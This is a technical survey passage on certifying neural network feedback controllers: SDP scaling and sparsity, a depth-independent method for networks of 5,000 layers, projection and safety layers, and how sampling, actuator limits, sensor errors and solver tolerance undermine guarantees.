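An SDP solver works in iterations, and each one solves a system of linear equations in all the unknowns. With $k$ unknown numbers and a matrix of $s$ rows, the work grows roughly as $k^2s^2$. Checking a fixed network involves only the Lyapunov matrix and one multiplier per neuron. In a projection the weights are unknown as well. For a plant with $n$ state variables, a controller with as many hidden states, and $p$ neurons, Junnarkar and colleagues give the orders

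$$\underbrace{(n^2+p)^2(n+p)^2}_{\text{check}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{(n+p)^6}_{\text{projection}}.$$

With $n = 2$, going from 16 neurons to 64 multiplies the computation by about 155 for the check and about 2,400 for the projection. Memory also limits the network's size because the solver stores a matrix with $k^2$ entries. For 250 neurons, a projection has roughly 63,000 unknowns, and this matrix alone would fill about 32 gigabytes.

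More precise constraints also enlarge the program. The off-by-one constraints of Yin and colleagues add filter states, so $n$ becomes $n + p$ in the formula for the check, and the check then grows as fast as the projection.

Most entries of the matrix are zero, because each layer exchanges signals only with its neighbours. Sparsity methods use this to break one large constraint into small ones. For example,

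$$\begin{bmatrix} 2&1&0\\1&2&1\\0&1&2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&1&2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each matrix on the right contains one two-by-two block, and both blocks are positive definite, so the matrix on the left is too. For patterns of zeros called chordal, such a split exists whenever the large matrix is positive semidefinite, so testing the smaller blocks accepts every matrix that testing the large one would.

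In a closed loop, the plant connects the last layer back to the first, turning the chain of layers into a ring. Including the plant's signals in every block makes the pattern chordal again. A network with 60 layers of 50 neurons, in a loop with four other signals, then needs 59 blocks of 104 rows each instead of one matrix with 3,004 rows. But the number of blocks and the number of unknowns they share still grow with depth.

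### Certifying a network with 5,000 layers

Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, make the size of the final SDP independent of depth. They compare two runs of the loop. Let $\delta\xi$ be the difference between the network's inputs in the two runs and $\delta w$ the difference between its outputs. Their method looks for matrices $Y_1$, $Y_2$ and $Y_3$ for which the network always satisfies

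$$\delta\xi^\top Y_1\,\delta\xi + 2\,\delta\xi^\top Y_3\,\delta w + \delta w^\top Y_2\,\delta w \le 0,$$

and for which the rest of the loop is stable with any component that satisfies this inequality. The hidden layers appear only in the first condition and the plant only in the second. Splitting the problem this way loses nothing, because suitable matrices exist exactly when the full SDP has a solution.

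A Lipschitz bound is the special case $Y_1 = -I$, $Y_2 = I/L$ and $Y_3 = 0$, which gives $\|\delta w\|^2 \le L\,\|\delta\xi\|^2$. It limits the size of $\delta w$ but ignores its sign. For example, in the loop $x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) - w(k)$ with $w = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the Lipschitz constant of the ReLU is 1, so the bound allows the difference between two runs to grow by half at each step. With a nonzero $Y_3$, the inequality can also include the fact that $\delta w$ lies between 0 and $\delta x$. The difference therefore at least halves at each step, and the loop is stable.

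The search for the three matrices alternates between small problems:

1. Fix $Y_1$ and choose the neurons' multipliers in every layer but the last, with a scalable algorithm for Lipschitz bounds.
2. Solve an SDP for $Y_2$, $Y_3$, the Lyapunov matrix and the last layer's multipliers. Its size depends only on the plant and the last two layers.
3. If the test fails, keep the network's multipliers, $Y_2$ and $Y_3$, improve $Y_1$, and start again.

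Fixing the earlier layers' multipliers in step 2 can make the method less accurate. If the method finds no certificate within ten rounds, it returns "unknown", even though the full SDP might have a solution.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on networks with 50 neurons per layer, using a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. They bounded the gain from a difference in disturbance to a difference in output. The table gives the best upper bound from each method, where lower is better. The small-gain test uses only a Lipschitz bound.

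| Method | 1 state, 20 layers | 1 state, 100 layers | 1 state, 5,000 layers | 5 states, 20 layers | 5 states, 100 layers | 5 states, 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SDP | 6.48 | out of memory | out of memory | 7.76 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Small-gain test | 7.40 | 7.35 | 7.61 | 9.82 | 9.72 | 10.29 |
| Alternating method | 6.51 | 6.49 | 6.92 | 7.91 | 7.98 | 7.72 |

The full SDP and its chordal version gave identical bounds up to 60 layers, and both ran out of memory at 80. The alternating method's bounds were within 3 per cent of theirs in every case those two finished. At 5,000 layers, the most accurate Lipschitz algorithm, which optimises all the layers together, ran out of memory, and the most accurate layer-by-layer algorithm took more than an hour. The bounds at that depth therefore come from cruder algorithms with closed-form formulas.

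The reduced SDP saves computation on deep networks, but control policies tend to be shallow and wide. Wang and colleagues also analysed a spacecraft docking controller that adds a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to an LQR controller. The full SDP for this controller has 522 rows and the reduced one has 266, so the full one could still be solved. The full SDP gave an upper bound of 1.15 on the gain, compared with 1.23 for the alternating method and 1.79 for the small-gain test.

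All three test loops are stable without their networks. The certificate requires this because its slope limits of 0 and 1 also allow neurons whose outputs never change. The method can therefore show that a stable loop stays stable when a very large network is added, but it can't certify a network that has to stabilise the plant on its own. It also doesn't prove that the state settles, since two trajectories can approach each other while both keep moving. Wang and colleagues construct a loop with a time-varying perturbation that passes the test but never settles.

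### The largest certified networks and plants

These are the largest examples in the papers discussed so far.

| Where the guarantee sits | Network | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Each action, with a Lyapunov function | any size | 6 state variables |
| Each action, with a safe set | any size | 10 state variables |
| Finished network, plant already stable | 250,000 neurons | 5 state variables |
| Finished network, plant unstable | 64 neurons | 2 state variables |
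| Each training step | 32 neurons | a power grid with ten generators |
| Architecture | 500 neurons | two vehicles, 8 state variables |
| Second network | a few thousand parameters | 8 state variables, or 12 for a neural model of the plant |

The network and the plant in a table row don't always come from the same experiment. For instance, training was already unreliable with 32 neurons, while the power grid controller had 20.

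A projection layer works with a network of any size because its constraints don't contain the network's weights, but the plant still limits its use. The layer of Yun and colleagues has one inequality per safety limit at each of 101 points along the simulated backup trajectory, plus nine others, for a total of 110 when the ceiling is the only safety limit. For a fixed number of inputs, the solving time grows in proportion to the number of inequalities. Computing how the backup trajectory depends on the present state takes work proportional to the cube of the number of state variables. Doubling the number of state variables therefore multiplies this work by eight, whereas on a grid with 100 points per axis, going from 10 state variables to 20 would multiply the number of points by $10^{20}$.

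### When the guarantee begins and what it takes to run

The approaches also differ in how much training happens before the guarantee holds.

| Where the guarantee sits | With exploration noise? | At every training step? | Work at each control step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | yes, if the noise comes before the layer | yes | the network and a projection |
| Finished network | no | no, only after the test | the network |
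| Each training step | only as a bound on the noise's effect | yes, with fixed weights | the network |
| Architecture | yes, if the noise is part of the learned input | yes | the network, a base controller and an observer |
| Second network | no | no, only after verification | the network, and a state estimator if needed |

With the method of Yun and colleagues, the system is safe once the backup policy is trained, even before the task policy is. Training the backup policy took 40 minutes for the quadrotor, and the rest of the training only improves tracking. During operation, each decision had to be made within 20 milliseconds and took well under one on a data-centre processor. A computer small enough for the vehicle to carry would probably be slower.

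Exploration noise must be added before the projection layer. In the scalar example for Donti and colleagues' layer, the corrected input at $x = 1$ was $-2$. Adding noise of 0.5 after the projection makes it $-1.5$, and $V$ no longer falls under the worst disturbance. Yun and colleagues avoid this by sampling the action first and then projecting it.

The Youla structure tolerates noise for a different reason. Its controller reconstructs $w$ using the input it applied, including the noise, so the noise doesn't disturb the reconstruction. In the scalar loop $x(k+1) = 0.4x(k) + v(k) + w(k)$, noise of at most 0.3 on $v$ eventually shifts the state by at most $0.3/(1 - 0.4) = 0.5$.

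For controllers certified at each training step, the gain bound on the effect of noise can be loose. Junnarkar and colleagues proved a bound of about 0.99 for the flexible rod, which guarantees only that noise with a root-mean-square size of 1 newton causes a root-mean-square position error of at most about 1 metre.

### Between two control updates

A proof in continuous time ignores the fact that a digital controller holds each input until its next update. For the plant $\dot x = x + u$ with $u = -Kx$, every gain above 1 is stable in continuous time. If the controller holds each input for a time $\Delta$, the next state is

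$$x(t+\Delta) = \big[e^{\Delta} - K(e^{\Delta} - 1)\big]\,x(t),$$

and the loop is stable only for gains between 1 and $(e^\Delta+1)/(e^\Delta-1)$. The upper limit is about 100 for updates every 0.02 seconds, 20 for every 0.1 seconds and 4 for every 0.5 seconds.

A projection layer doesn't stop a network from reacting too strongly. An input of $-30x$ makes $V$ fall very fast at the moment of measurement, so the layer leaves the input unchanged. With updates every 0.1 seconds, the state overshoots zero and reaches about $-2.05$ times its previous value at each update, so the loop diverges.

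Safety layers have the same problem. With the earlier cart at $d = 1$ and $v = 0.5$, the barrier condition allows an acceleration of 0.75. If the controller holds this input for a full second, the cart ends up 0.125 metres from the wall at a speed of 1.25 and needs 0.78 metres to stop. With updates every 0.05 seconds, the layer corrects the input long before that. The guarantee of Yun and colleagues therefore requires a high enough control rate.

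The proof by Junnarkar and colleagues is in continuous time, so it doesn't strictly cover their simulations, where the controller holds its inputs for 10 milliseconds on the pendulum and 1 millisecond on the rod. A discrete-time proof avoids this mismatch if its model describes the held input correctly. The docking model of Wang and colleagues does so only approximately. It updates once a second, and a thrust of 1 newton on the 12-kilogram spacecraft changes the velocity in that second but not the position, although a real spacecraft would move about 4 centimetres. For a linear plant, the matrix exponential gives the exact step and removes the error.

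### Actuator limits and sensor errors

A certificate that assumes an unlimited actuator can fail badly on a real one. The policy $u = -0.8x$ stabilises the plant $x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k)$ from every state, but if $u$ is limited to between −1 and 1, the loop diverges from any state with $|x| > 5$. Yin and colleagues include the limit in their proof, and Yun and colleagues include it among the constraints of their layer.

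The other certified controllers often rely on inputs staying below the actuator's limit. Junnarkar and colleagues restricted the force on the cart to 20 newtons during training but not in the final tests. The forces in their plotted trajectories never reached that limit, but the certificate does not guarantee this. In their nonlinear test, Barbara and colleagues heavily penalized inputs above a threshold. The trained policy exceeded the threshold only slightly and briefly, but a real actuator would have cut off the excess.

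Sensor errors have a limited effect if the observer is contracting. Suppose its errors shrink at least as fast as $\beta\alpha^k$, and disturbances and noise add at most $D$ to the error at each step. The bound that Barbara and colleagues use in their proofs then keeps the estimation error below about

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}\,D$$

once the initial error has died out. With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, this is ten times the error added per step. The learned input doesn't appear in the bound, so no choice of weights can make the estimate worse than this.

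A gain bound can also cover sensor noise. In the model of Junnarkar and colleagues, the disturbance can enter the measurements as well as the plant, but in their flexible-rod test it entered only at the input.

A safety layer lets the state reach the boundary, so it needs an explicit margin. If the cart's sensor overstates the distance by 0.2 metres, the cart may stop 0.2 metres too late and hit the wall. Subtracting 0.2 from $h$ restores the guarantee for that error.

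### Solver tolerance

Solvers stop when the constraints hold to within a small tolerance. If this tolerance is $10^{-6}$, a solver may certify an unstable scalar loop that multiplies the state by 1.0000001 per step, because $V = x^2$ then rises by only about $2\times10^{-7}x^2$. At 50 steps a second, the state takes about 39 hours to double, so no ordinary test would reveal the error. Requiring a margin larger than the tolerance and then recomputing the eigenvalues of the final matrix fixes this. The same applies to the method of Wang and colleagues, which accepts a controller when a computed number is below zero.

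Training can also run into numerical problems. To recover the weights after a projection, Junnarkar and colleagues invert matrices that can be nearly singular. They avoid such matrices by accepting a point up to 5 or 10 per cent further away than the nearest one, and by tightening one of the constraints with a parameter $t$. On the pendulum, the normalised cost was 0.05 with no tightening ($t = 1$), 0.03 with $t = 1.5$ and 0.24 with $t = 2$. Too much protection against rounding errors can therefore harm performance more than the stability constraint does.

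For a projection layer, a small solver error usually does little damage. If the cart is moving at 2 metres per second and brakes with a force one part in a million too weak, it stops 2 micrometres too late. Larger numerical failures are a bigger concern. Donti and colleagues, for example, attribute the instability of robust MPC on their quadrotor to such a failure.

### Tests on hardware

Wang, Junnarkar, Barbara, Yun and their colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, where delays, sensor errors and actuator limits appear only if someone programs them in. Yun and colleagues name hardware tests as a next step. The flexible-rod test comes closest to a trial on a real machine, because the plant differed from the model in the certificate. Junnarkar and colleagues could check that the difference lay within the assumed bound by comparing the frequency responses of the two models, but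 on a real cart they would have to measure the response.

Hardware tests can expose a false assumption, but establishing a low failure rate takes many runs. If $n$ independent runs all succeed, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. For the simulated quadrotor, 10,000 safe episodes would imply a failure rate below 0.03 per cent for the same starting conditions, whereas a hundred real flights without a violation would imply only that the rate is below 3 per cent.
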